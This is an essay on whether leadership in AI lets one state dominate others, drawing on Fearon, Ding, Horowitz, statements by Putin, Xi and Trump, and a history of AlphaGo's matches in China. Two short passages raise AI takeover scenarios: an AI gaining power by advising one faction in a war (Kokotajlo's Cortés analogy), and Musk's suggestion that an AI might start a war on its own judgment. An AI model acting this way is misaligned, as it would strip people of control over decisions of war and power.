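Fearon's main objection is that too many things would have to go right at once, with no chance to rehearse. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons within a very short time, using thousands of pieces of hardware and software that had never worked together in a real war. To take a made-up example, if a strike depends on a thousand separate steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 37 per cent. Backups would improve the odds, but nobody could measure by how much. Rodriguez's guests make a similar point about a first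 strike that is 95 per cent effective. If that means one weapon in twenty survives, a rival with 300 warheads would have 15 left.

The defender can also make the search harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air and choosing routes at random, since no intelligence, however great, can predict a truly random choice. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. He also draws on Edward Geist's argument that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. The rest of the argument does not depend on so strong a claim, which is also harder for an outsider to check.

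Missile defence looks even less promising as a route to domination. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, and cites an Iranial attack in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. By those figures about three got through, which would have been a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads. Fearon expects rivals to respond to better defences with more missiles, decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, and if that fails, to deliver warheads by other means. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

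This argument can go on indefinitely, because one side can answer each new defence by imagining a more capable AI. Fearon compares it to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play. If a writer may credit AI with any power that physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once, since nobody could trust even their own government with such an AI. Fearon has a point, but he can't prove that the real limits on AI's power lie where he puts them.

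Timing is the weaker part of his case. His countermeasures are mostly steps a state could take if it saw the danger coming, and he concedes that AI might make a first strike against today's forces more promising. He expects the other side to respond, at a speed that would depend on its politics and organisation. The leading state would therefore have to act before its rival adapted. In that time it would need to build and deploy the sensors, drones or interceptors, preferably unnoticed, and then trust them to work the first time it used them. To dominate the whole world, it would have to do this against every nuclear power at once.

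Fearon uses North Korea to show the value of a secure deterrent. It has 7 per cent of America's population, 2 per cent of China's, and a minuscule economy. Yet neither the United States nor China could safely invade it, and the United States has not managed to coerce it into giving up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may win if it cares more about the issue.

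His argument applies only to the nine states that have nuclear weapons. For the rest, including some of the world's richest countries, a rival's large lead in conventional arms could matter as much as it did for Iraq, unless a nuclear-armed ally backed them.

### Economic growth

The Industrial Revolution is the strongest precedent for turning wealth into power. In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

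That change took more than a century. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could produce something like it within a decade, because once robots can do physical work, growth might reach tens of per cent a year. If two equal economies grow at 30 and 3 per cent a year, the first is about ten times as large after ten years, which is roughly the ratio between European and Chinese manufacturing in 1900. But this example assumes that the slower country goes the whole decade without the new technology. If it starts growing at 30 per cent two years after the leader, the leader's economy is never more than about 1.6 times as large. A lead in AI would therefore produce this kind of advantage through growth only if the lead were very long or the leader could deny the technology to others, and only if robotics advanced nearly as fast as software.

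Wealth gives a state less power over a nuclear-armed rival than it once did. Fearon argues that even massive growth would not let a country take and hold a nuclear rival's territory, and he doubts it would bring much coercive power either. Weaker states are more vulnerable, to companies as well as governments. Segal points out that the leading AI firms could cut such states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A government that could direct those decisions would have power, without using military force, over countries that had come to depend on its companies.

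### Planning and persuasion

An AI that plans better than any general staff could make a state's existing forces more effective. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) describes layers of algorithms that would coordinate many units at once and help commanders adjust their plans during a battle. An AI might achieve even more through persuasion. In the discussion of Grace's notes, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each, largely by recruiting local allies. He imagined an AI coming to power in a similar way, by advising one side in a war between human factions. Other readers objected that disease also helped the Spaniards a great deal, because they were immune and their enemies were not.

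Better planning can be decisive only if the future is predictable enough to exploit. Fearon doubts that it is, at least over long periods, because wars depend on too many small events that nobody can observe. He also considers it fanciful that a government could use AI propaganda to persuade huge majorities of whatever it wanted. He expects such propaganda to make people more divided and more distrustful of everything they hear, as social media already has. Division and distrust would weaken a rival state without giving the leading state control of it.

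He has no answer for an AI that could work out how to blackmail or brainwash a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear forces, and writes, "Okay, not sure what could be done in that case." Blackmailing a few people requires no new physics or factories, and it might be the hardest item on the list for a rival to notice. But it is very far from a reliable way to disarm a state, since a single official who reported the approach would expose it.

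### Ding on past industrial revolutions

All these routes assume that power goes to the country that has the best AI first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this misreads history. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* opposes the "leading sectors" theory, which historians such as Paul Kennedy made popular, according to an IMF review (2024). The theory holds that a country rises by dominating the new industries of its day. Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, describes this dominance as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

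Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in nearly every part of an economy. He told the China Leadership Monitor, in *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, that technologies have an impact only when they spread to the people who might use them. The country that spreads a general-purpose technology best therefore gains productivity across its whole economy, whoever invented it.

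Ding's first case is Britain. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argues that its early lead came from the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanisation through its entire economy, which the Netherlands and France did not match. Historians often credit cotton textiles, the spectacular new industry of the time, instead. A more recent case is Japan, which led in consumer electronics and some kinds of semiconductor in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, as many people had expected it to.

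Counting a country's inventions is therefore a poor way to measure its prospects. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) says that assessments of China have relied too heavily on its capacity to innovate and should give more weight to its capacity to spread new technology. He told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies, and that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things.

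### Horowitz on armed forces

Horowitz makes a similar argument about military power. He compares AI to the combustion engine and electricity, "enabling" technologies that become part of many weapons, and says the effect of such technologies depends on how armed forces reorganise to use them. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at using battleships and saw carriers mainly as bases for aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could strike on its own. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios, trucks and aircraft, but Germany had worked out how to combine them and defeated France within weeks.

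A new way of fighting can be very hard to copy even when everyone can see it. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate aircraft carriers as the Americans did, and failed. In Horowitz's "adoption capacity" theory, the difficulty depends on how much money the change requires and how much it disrupts the organisation. Disruption is especially hard to accept when it threatens the people in charge, such as fighter pilots in an air force that is considering drones. Leading militaries tend to find it harder to accept because they already believe they are ahead.

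Who gains depends on where military AI comes from. If armed forces can mostly adapt commercial AI, Horowitz expects it to spread quickly, as railways did in the nineteenth century, and the first mover's advantage to be brief. Countries such as Germany, Japan and Singapore could lead or follow close behind, and rich states with small populations could use machines in place of soldiers they can't recruit. If the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart, or if only the wealthiest states can afford the computing power, the advantage would last longer and go to the United States, China and perhaps Russia. There has been some support for both forecasts since 2018. Open models have stayed close behind the best models, but most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

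Horowitz wrote mainly about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task. In a short passage on AGI, he says that being first to develop it would matter in its own right only if it locked in economic or military leadership before others caught up, and he thinks a lead that large is unlikely.

Aschenbrenner could reply to Ding and Horowitz that superintelligence would handle its own adoption. Britain had to train mechanics and navies had to retrain admirals, but a country with a billion artificial engineers could have them redesign its factories and rewrite its military doctrine. If he is right, the bottleneck that Ding and Horowitz found in every earlier case would largely disappear, and the inventor would also be the fastest user. Some delay still seems likely. AI can propose a new structure for an air force in an afternoon, but the people who would lose their commands must still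 agree to it or be overruled, and generals must decide whether to trust a system they have never seen fight. These delays would affect the leader as well as its rivals, and would use up part of any lead.

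## What have Putin and other leaders said about leading in AI?

Strategists argue about how AI could give one state power over others. The best-known claim that it could came from President Vladimir Putin, who was speaking to schoolchildren in 2017 and gave no argument for it. He largely took the claim back in 2026.

### The lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin gave a televised "open lesson" at a careers forum. The organisers expected more than a million pupils to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). RIA News's *President of Russia* (2017) said beforehand that the space agency Roskosmos, the nuclear company Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre, would help talented schoolchildren choose their future work.

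The Kremlin's English text contains only Putin's opening remarks, which don't mention AI. He told the pupils that some countries had larger populations than Russia and others had much more effective technology, so Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He called these countries competitors and said this was not the day to talk about enemies. His famous sentence about AI must have come later in the lesson, and English readers know it from news reports.

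RT's *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'*, from the Russian state-funded broadcaster, translates it as "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The wording in the Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) is nearly identical. The Russian phrase, which Regnum's *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России* quotes, is *vlastelin mira*, "master" or "lord" of the world. (The Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings* uses the same noun.)

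The two reports differ more in how they summarise him. The Associated Press (AP) began its story by saying that whoever reaches "a breakthrough" in AI will come to dominate the world, and RT wrote in its introduction that whoever masters AI first will rule the world. Putin's sentence mentions neither a breakthrough nor being first, so both summaries sound more like a prediction about a race to superintelligence than his own words do.

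Both reports also contain remarks that people who repeat the line usually leave out. In AP's translation, Putin said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. RT reported that he did not want anyone to "monopolize" the field, and the American local news site GantNews reported that he warned against a monopoly in any one "pair of hands". He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already did with nuclear technology. AP, but not RT, also reported his prediction that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones lost to the enemy's would have "no other choice but to surrender".

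Putin said all this in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow, according to the Kremlin, RIA News and the captions on AP's own photographs. AIwire's *Putin*, which cites AP, wrongly puts the students in Moscow. The mistake probably comes from the dateline "MOSCOW" at the top of the Associated Press's *Putin* (2017), a copy of the story in a local American newspaper. A dateline normally shows where the agency filed its report, which may not be where the event took place.

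### What did he mean?

Taken literally, Putin's sentence is a domination claim, and his worry about a monopoly suggests he thought one was possible. But he didn't explain how a leader in AI would rule the world, and none of the published quotations concerns superintelligence. His one concrete example was drones, which armed forces already had in 2017. Better drones could shift the balance of power among states (the electricity claim) without giving one state control of all the others.

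Putin's promise to share AI is also hard to reconcile with a literal reading of his remark, since a government that expected leadership in AI to let it rule the world would be unlikely to give that lead away. His comparison with nuclear technology suggests a more limited offer, because Russia sells power reactors abroad but keeps its nuclear weapons.

Putin was trying to interest teenagers in science, and in the same 45 minutes he discussed space, medicine and devices operated by eye movement. TWZ's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* concludes that he wasn't speaking specifically about military uses of AI, though it also quotes his remark about drones. He had said something similar six weeks earlier, in less striking language, but that remark never became famous. According to the Kremlin's *Meeting with students from Sirius Educational Centre* (2017),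 he told gifted pupils in Sochi that July that biotechnology would be a key area of development, along with digital technologies and AI.

### How the sentence spread

WIRED opened its report by saying that Russian students had received "tips on planetary domination", a passage that CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* reproduces. Some outlets reported that Russia would use AI to take over the world. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, corrected them by quoting Putin's remark about monopoly. He also connected it to Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk's fear of a fast takeoff to superintelligence. That connection made Putin sound as if he had joined a debate about superintelligence, when he may simply have been praising a promising field.

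Musk replied on Twitter on 4 September, three days after Putin's careers talk. "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo," he wrote, in a post that Fortune (2017) reproduced. The post began with "China, Russia", although Putin had named no rival in the quoted remarks. According to The Moscow Times, Musk added that an AI might start the war itself if it judged a pre-emptive strike to be the most likely way to win.

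China's state broadcaster carried the story in English as well. Wang's *Putin* included the remarks about monopoly, sharing and drones, but its headline used the line about becoming ruler of the world. Michael Horowitz then opened his academic paper *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* with that line, and credited Putin with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics".

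### Russia's position in AI

Putin acknowledged to the pupils that Russia was behind. It didn't adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019, more than two years later. The decree adopting it, published in translation by CSET as *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019), ordered annual progress reports to the president and funding in the federal budgets for 2020 to 2030.

Russia is still far from the lead. According to Adam Segal's figures, countries other than the United States and China, including Russia, together had only about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing cluster performance in May 2025. Regnum, a Russian news agency, describes Russia more favourably, as one of the few countries that has its own models, trains them on its own computers and exports its technology. This may all be true, but a country can have its own models without their being good. According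 to RIA Novosti Crimea's *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026), Putin conceded in November 2026 that some countries invest much more money in AI, but insisted that Russian specialists could compete with anyone.

This helps explain Putin's less famous remarks of 2017, when he opposed a monopoly on AI and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it took the lead. A country that is behind has good reason to oppose a monopoly, and promising to share a future lead doesn't require it to give up anything now.

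### Putin's correction

In the following years Putin talked more about "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country develops and controls itself. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reported that by November 2024 the authorities had hurriedly turned his statements on the subject into a patriotic lesson for older pupils. In February 2026 he created a commission on AI, and in September he ordered the central collection of data for training Russian models, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*.

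On 26 November 2026, Putin spoke at an AI conference held by Sber, Russia's largest bank. According to the Russian text in Interfax's *Президент предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ в России*, he recalled saying almost ten years earlier that a country that achieved leadership in creating AI would be master of the world. In 2017 he had said only "the one who", and AIwire had to guess whether he meant a company, a country or a region.

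He added that the situation had since changed radically and that owning even the newest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or lasting development. To lead, a country also had to get people and autonomous systems working well together and reorganise its management, production and social services around them. TASS's *IN BRIEF*, a summary by the state news agency, softens the admission by reporting that it "was once believed" that the leader in AI would rule the world, while an English version in Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) keeps the words "I said".

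Putin now expects AI to spread through the whole economy and become a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize". This is the electricity claim, and it is close to Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion. Putin was speaking about today's systems, including AI agents, so he has withdrawn his prediction only for those. The published reports of the speech contain nothing about superintelligence, so they don't show whether he thinks it would be different.

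Most of the speech was about dependence. Putin warned that foreigners might press a "button" and make everything in Russia stop working, something he said Russia had already experienced, and that models trained on foreign values would quietly pass those values on to millions of users. He was also sceptical about the spending race. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he said that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, that their commercial success was "most likely not guaranteed", and that banks that lent to such projects were taking a risk.

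A country that can't outspend the United States has an obvious interest in saying that spending doesn't decide who leads in AI. *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), a Bulgarian commentary published by Pogled.info, asks whether the technology has really changed or Moscow is trying to rewrite the rules of a game it can't afford, and concludes that it is probably some of each. That seems fair, but Putin's motive doesn't make him wrong. Ding, who doesn't share that motive, reached a similar view from the history of earlier technologies.

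Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, made a more modest claim at the same conference. According to *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi* (2026), he said that his country needed its own technology and, most importantly, had to be able to apply it in the real economy. He supported this with figures on online government services and software exports.

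### Xi Jinping

Xi has spoken about AI differently at home and abroad. In October 2018 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. According to the official account, he told them that developing AI faster would help China gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology. This is an electricity claim, and he made it to set priorities for the party and the officials under it.

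Xi has stressed cooperation when speaking to foreign leaders. At the 2025 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), in South Korea, he proposed a world organisation to set rules for AI and make it a "public good for the international community", as Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. He added that AI should benefit people in all countries. Donald Trump had left before the leaders met, and his government had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. Analysts had expected Xi to use the summit to present China as the champion of cooperation. Hosting the next summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called AI a driver of innovation and growth, as paraphrased in Ta Nea's *Σύνοδος APEC* (2026).

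Neither summit speech contains anything like "ruler of the world", but that is weak evidence about what Xi thinks. A leader who believed that the winner in AI would dominate everyone else would have good reason not to say so to countries whose support he wanted.

### Donald Trump

Trump's wording comes closest to a domination claim. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote on Truth Social on 14 September 2026, as quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026). He repeated the line at the United Nations General Assembly that month. In late September he said at the White House that the race with China would have only a winner and a loser, with no second place, according to the Russian newspaper MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). In November he said that whoever won this race would win everything, as El Watan News's *ترامب* (2026) reported in Arabic. In December he called the microchip the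 most powerful weapon in the world, according to the tabloid site Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

Trump's explanations are much less dramatic. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social, Dropping Nine Posts* (2026) collects his posts of 14 September, in which he called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil or the internet. At the United Nations he added the Industrial Revolution to the comparison. These comparisons support the modest claim or the electricity claim, because many countries grew rich from oil and the internet without anyone winning either. According to MK, Trump also gave no date or condition for victory. A race to superintelligence might have a finishing line, but it is hard to see what one would be in a contest over economic growth.

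Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI, including existing systems, which could make his words sound more like Bostrom's than they are. At the United Nations, he said he preferred the term to "artificial intelligence", according to Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*. On 8 October, he wrote that the White House considered anyone who still used the old term "THE ENEMY!", according to De La Garza's *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House* (2026). The headline of the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release about a television interview, lists superintelligence alongside China and Iran as one of the president's topics. In the same series of posts in which he wrote that the winner wins, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

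Those posts were part of a domestic argument. AI researchers had just warned publicly that the technology might kill everyone, the heads of leading AI companies had supported slowing down, and many Americans didn't want data centres near their homes. An August survey cited in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* found that 75 per cent opposed building them in their communities. Trump answered that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. The New Republic also reports that he had bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. At the United Nations he used the same slogan against what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

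### Belief, policy or neither?

Politicians choose their public statements to suit an audience, so the statements are poor evidence of what they believe. They are better evidence when a politician says the same thing to people who would rather hear something else, or accepts some loss for saying it.

Trump's statements meet part of this test. He said much the same to his supporters, to the United Nations and to reporters over about three months, and he consistently opposed rules that might slow American companies. Slovenske novice's *Trojica velesil na Kitajskem* reports that at the Shenzhen summit he called AI almost entirely good and spoke against heavy regulation. His statements are fair evidence of a policy, but a president who only wanted economic growth or higher share prices could hold the same policy, so they don't show that he believes the winner of an AI race would dominate the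 world.

Putin's 2017 sentence is weak evidence of his beliefs or of Russian policy. The national strategy came two years later, and the reports and budgets in its decree don't depend on a belief in world domination. His 2026 speech is better evidence of policy, because in it he ordered a new version of the strategy and proposed a national action plan. Xi's proposal for a world AI organisation is likewise evidence of Chinese diplomacy. His remarks to the Politburo are probably a better guide to his priorities than his summit speeches, although the party published those remarks and so expected outsiders to read them.

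These leaders' statements are not evidence that AI leadership brings power over other states, and none of the leaders offered a mechanism that strategists hadn't already examined in more detail. Their words may still affect what other governments do. If officials in Beijing take "wins everything" literally, they have a reason to speed up their own programme, and officials in Washington may then see that as proof of a race. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond. Putin's "ruler of the world" remark could have this effect on anyone who hadn't heard the rest of the lesson, and he didn't correct it until nine years later.

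## What did AlphaGo do, and how was it received in China?

AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen three months before Putin's lesson in Yaroslavl. It had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul a year earlier. There is good evidence that the 2016 match had a huge Chinese audience, but much less evidence that the 2017 match did. There is little evidence that the Chinese public concluded that China had fallen behind, which a Sputnik moment would require.

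### Why Go was hard for computers

People have played Go, or *weiqi* in Chinese, for more than 2,500 years. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Kai-Fu Lee writes in *AI Superpowers* that the basic rules fit in nine sentences.

In principle, a computer could play perfectly by working through every possible continuation to the end of the game. If a player has about b legal moves each turn and a game lasts about d turns, there are roughly b^d continuations. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives b as 35 and d as 80 for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. The number of continuations therefore has 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go, too many for any computer to search in either game.

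Chess programs get around this by looking some moves ahead and scoring the position they reach. A rough score is easy in chess, because a player who is a queen down is usually losing. In Go every stone is worth the same, and a group of stones that looks lost may decide the game fifty moves later. Many researchers therefore thought that a computer could not score Go positions well enough. Instead of scoring positions, the best earlier programs played the game to the end many times from the current position, with partly random moves, and counted how often each side won. This was enough for them to play at the level of a strong amateur.

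### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo used neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. DeepMind first trained a "policy network", which proposes moves, to predict the next move in 30 million positions from games that people had played on an internet server. On positions not used in training, the network predicted the move correctly 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best previous system.

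DeepMind then trained a copy of the network to win games, rather than just predict a good player's moves, by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The only feedback came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely, a method called reinforcement learning. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

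DeepMind then built a "value network", which estimates from a position who will win. The first version, trained on complete human games, mostly memorised how those games had ended. Consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so each extra position added little information. The network's error was about twice as large on new positions as on its training data (0.37 against 0.19). DeepMind solved the problem by having the program play 30 million games against itself and training the network on a single position from each. After that the two errors were almost equal, at 0.234 and 0.226.

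During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a "tree search", which explores the branching continuations from the current position. It ran many simulated games, and at each branch it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have included this move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is how many times the search has tried it. At first P mattered most, so the search concentrated on moves that a good human player might make. The bonus u falls to half its initial value after one try and to a tenth after nine, so Q gradually mattered more. Whenever the search reached a new position, AlphaGo took the value network's estimate and also played the game to the end with a smaller, much faster policy network. An equal mix of the two results worked best. When its time was up, AlphaGo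 played the move it had tried most often.

Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with proposals from the original policy network than from the stronger one that had improved through self-play. They suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. In a tournament against other Go programs, AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games.

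### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board, which experts had thought was at least a decade away. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, when Nature published the paper.

Lee Sedol was a much more famous opponent, with 18 world titles. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, he at first predicted that he would win in a landslide. He played AlphaGo in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 and lost by four games to one.

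The best-known move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. Google estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Although AlphaGo had learned from human games, its search method allowed it to play such a move. A move that people almost never make starts with a tiny bonus, but if the few simulations that try it go well, Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until he saw this move and decided that it was creative. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move, the 78th, that Google rated as equally improbable. He is the only person to have beaten AlphaGo in any of its 74 official games, according to Wikipedia.

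Ke Jie, then 18, had written on social media that AlphaGo might beat Lee Sedol but would not beat Ke himself. Some months later, an unknown online player called "Master" won more than 50 games in a row against the world's elite. On 4 January 2017, the Go world learned that Master was a new version of AlphaGo and that three of its wins had been against Ke. The former world champion Gu Li then gave Ke a 10 per cent chance of winning even one game against it, according to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity's Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017).

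Ke played three games at Wuzhen, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017, and lost them all. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. This doesn't show that he nearly won, because the training method in the 2016 paper rewarded a half-point win as much as a fifty-point win, so a program trained that way gains nothing by risking a win for a bigger margin. Ke had 13 minutes left of his three hours, while AlphaGo had used less than half of its time. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition at the end of the event (American Go E-Journal, 2017).

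### Did 280 million Chinese people watch?

According to Kai-Fu Lee, the five games against Lee Sedol drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers. The number comes from Google, but John Power, who covered Japan for the American Go E-Journal, reported that it was Google's estimate of the "cumulative live audience" for all five games, including YouTube as well as internet and television broadcasts across the Far East. It therefore covers several countries, and anyone who watched all five games was presumably counted five times. The average is 56 million viewers per game across all those countries.

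The figure has changed meaning more than once. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) reports that 280 million people watched live as AlphaGo played one baffling move. It places the move in the third game, but seems to mean move 37 from the second. Google DeepMind's page now gives a vaguer figure of over 200 million people worldwide for the whole match.

The best figure for viewers in China alone is about 60 million. *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (McDonald, 2017), an Associated Press report, attributes this figure to Google and says these people watched online. Nina Haikara, writing for the University of Toronto, reports over 60 million Chinese viewers for the first game and says television networks in China, South Korea and Japan also showed the match live. Google's announcement after the match mentioned only "tens of millions" of people watching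 streams in China, plus 200 million page views for a hashtag about the match on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter.

Google had an interest in a large audience, and there seems to be no independent count. But even 60 million would be about 8 per cent of China's internet users at the time, a remarkable number for a board game between a South Korean and a computer. The main YouTube channel peaked at just under 100,000 viewers during the first game, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Caixin Global's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title* (2017) said a year later that the match had "transfixed China for a week".

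Jeffrey Ding says in the Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, also spiked after the match. A similar spike followed later that year, after the Obama administration published three reports on AI. The first spike is good evidence that the match made many Chinese people curious about AI, but it doesn't show whether they were alarmed or thought China was behind.

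### The blocked broadcast of May 2017

The Chinese authorities banned live coverage of the Ke Jie match a few days before it began. The match should have attracted an even larger audience, because it took place in China, it featured a Chinese celebrity, and the Chinese Go Association and the Zhejiang provincial sports bureau organised it jointly with Google. A video editor at a streaming company in Shanghai told Quartz that her company had already sent staff to Wuzhen and had to recall them when it learned of the ban on 19 May.

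A leaked directive, published by the censorship-tracking site China Digital Times, told websites to withdraw any live stream they had announced. It also banned live text commentary and photographs, according to the International Business Times' *Why did China censor DeepMind AlphaGo's match against 19-year-old world Go champion*. Nobody could identify who had issued it, but three Chinese journalists told Quartz they had received similar orders by word of mouth. One was told not to mention Google at all.

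Neither the state broadcaster, China Central Television, nor the video site Youku showed the first game, according to Sixth Tone. McDonald reported no television coverage and said that newspaper reports were brief and left out Google's name. But a Reuters story in Fortune (2017) says that Chinese news outlets and social media reported the match widely, and Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese military, describes extensive coverage in official media. The ban applied to live coverage, so newspapers could still report a result afterwards, and many short articles would be consistent with what McDonald, Reuters and Kania describe.

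Newsweek (2019) is harder to reconcile with the ban. It describes Kai-Fu Lee in his Beijing office "glued to the television" during the Ke Jie match, "with most of China watching". Most of China was almost certainly not watching. In his own book, Lee says only that he was looking out of his office window during the match, and he doesn't mention a television. The magazine, or Lee when he spoke to it, may have confused this match with the one in 2016, which Chinese television did show. Lee could also have watched a foreign stream, since some people in China use virtual private networks to get past the censors.

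Determined fans could still follow the match because several sites, including the video platform Bilibili, copied each move onto a virtual board without showing pictures from the hall. Others were angry at missing the match. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (Martin, 2017) quotes one Weibo user who felt "terrible" at losing the chance to see a historic moment.

The reason for the ban is unknown. Many people in China blamed the government's bad relations with Google, which closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking. Google's logos were visible on the official stream. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Seoul match was also a Google event and Chinese viewers could watch it live. Perhaps the authorities minded more when Google was hosting in China, or when the likely loser was Chinese. Whatever the reason for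 the ban, the Seoul match of March 2016 is a much better candidate for a shock to the whole country than the match of May 2017.

### Players, teachers and researchers

Much of the public comment in 2017 was about Ke Jie. Sixth Tone reported that some people online mocked him for his earlier boasts, but most called him a hero. Commenters tended to treat the match as a contest between people and machines, whereas the American reaction to Sputnik was about a rival country.

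There were also some grounds for seeing the matches as a national contest. Kania (2017) writes in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that China's leaders could have found it awkward to see foreign AI defeat the country's best players. Chinese scientists had reportedly planned to challenge AlphaGo with their own program, but apparently didn't manage it. Kai-Fu Lee says that people in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, took AlphaGo's wins as a challenge and an inspiration. Lee is a good source on the mood among investors and engineers, but they were a small part of the audience.

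Go players had the most to lose from AlphaGo, but some soon became calm about its victories. Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to about 50 preschoolers in Wuzhen, worried after Lee Sedol's defeat that AI would kill the game. After Ke's defeat, he said he was "indifferent to the results now" and was thinking about how AI could help players, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*. Ke said that AlphaGo had played like a human the year before and now played like "a god of Go". He planned to concentrate on human opponents and treat the program more as a teacher, according to the American Go E-Journal.

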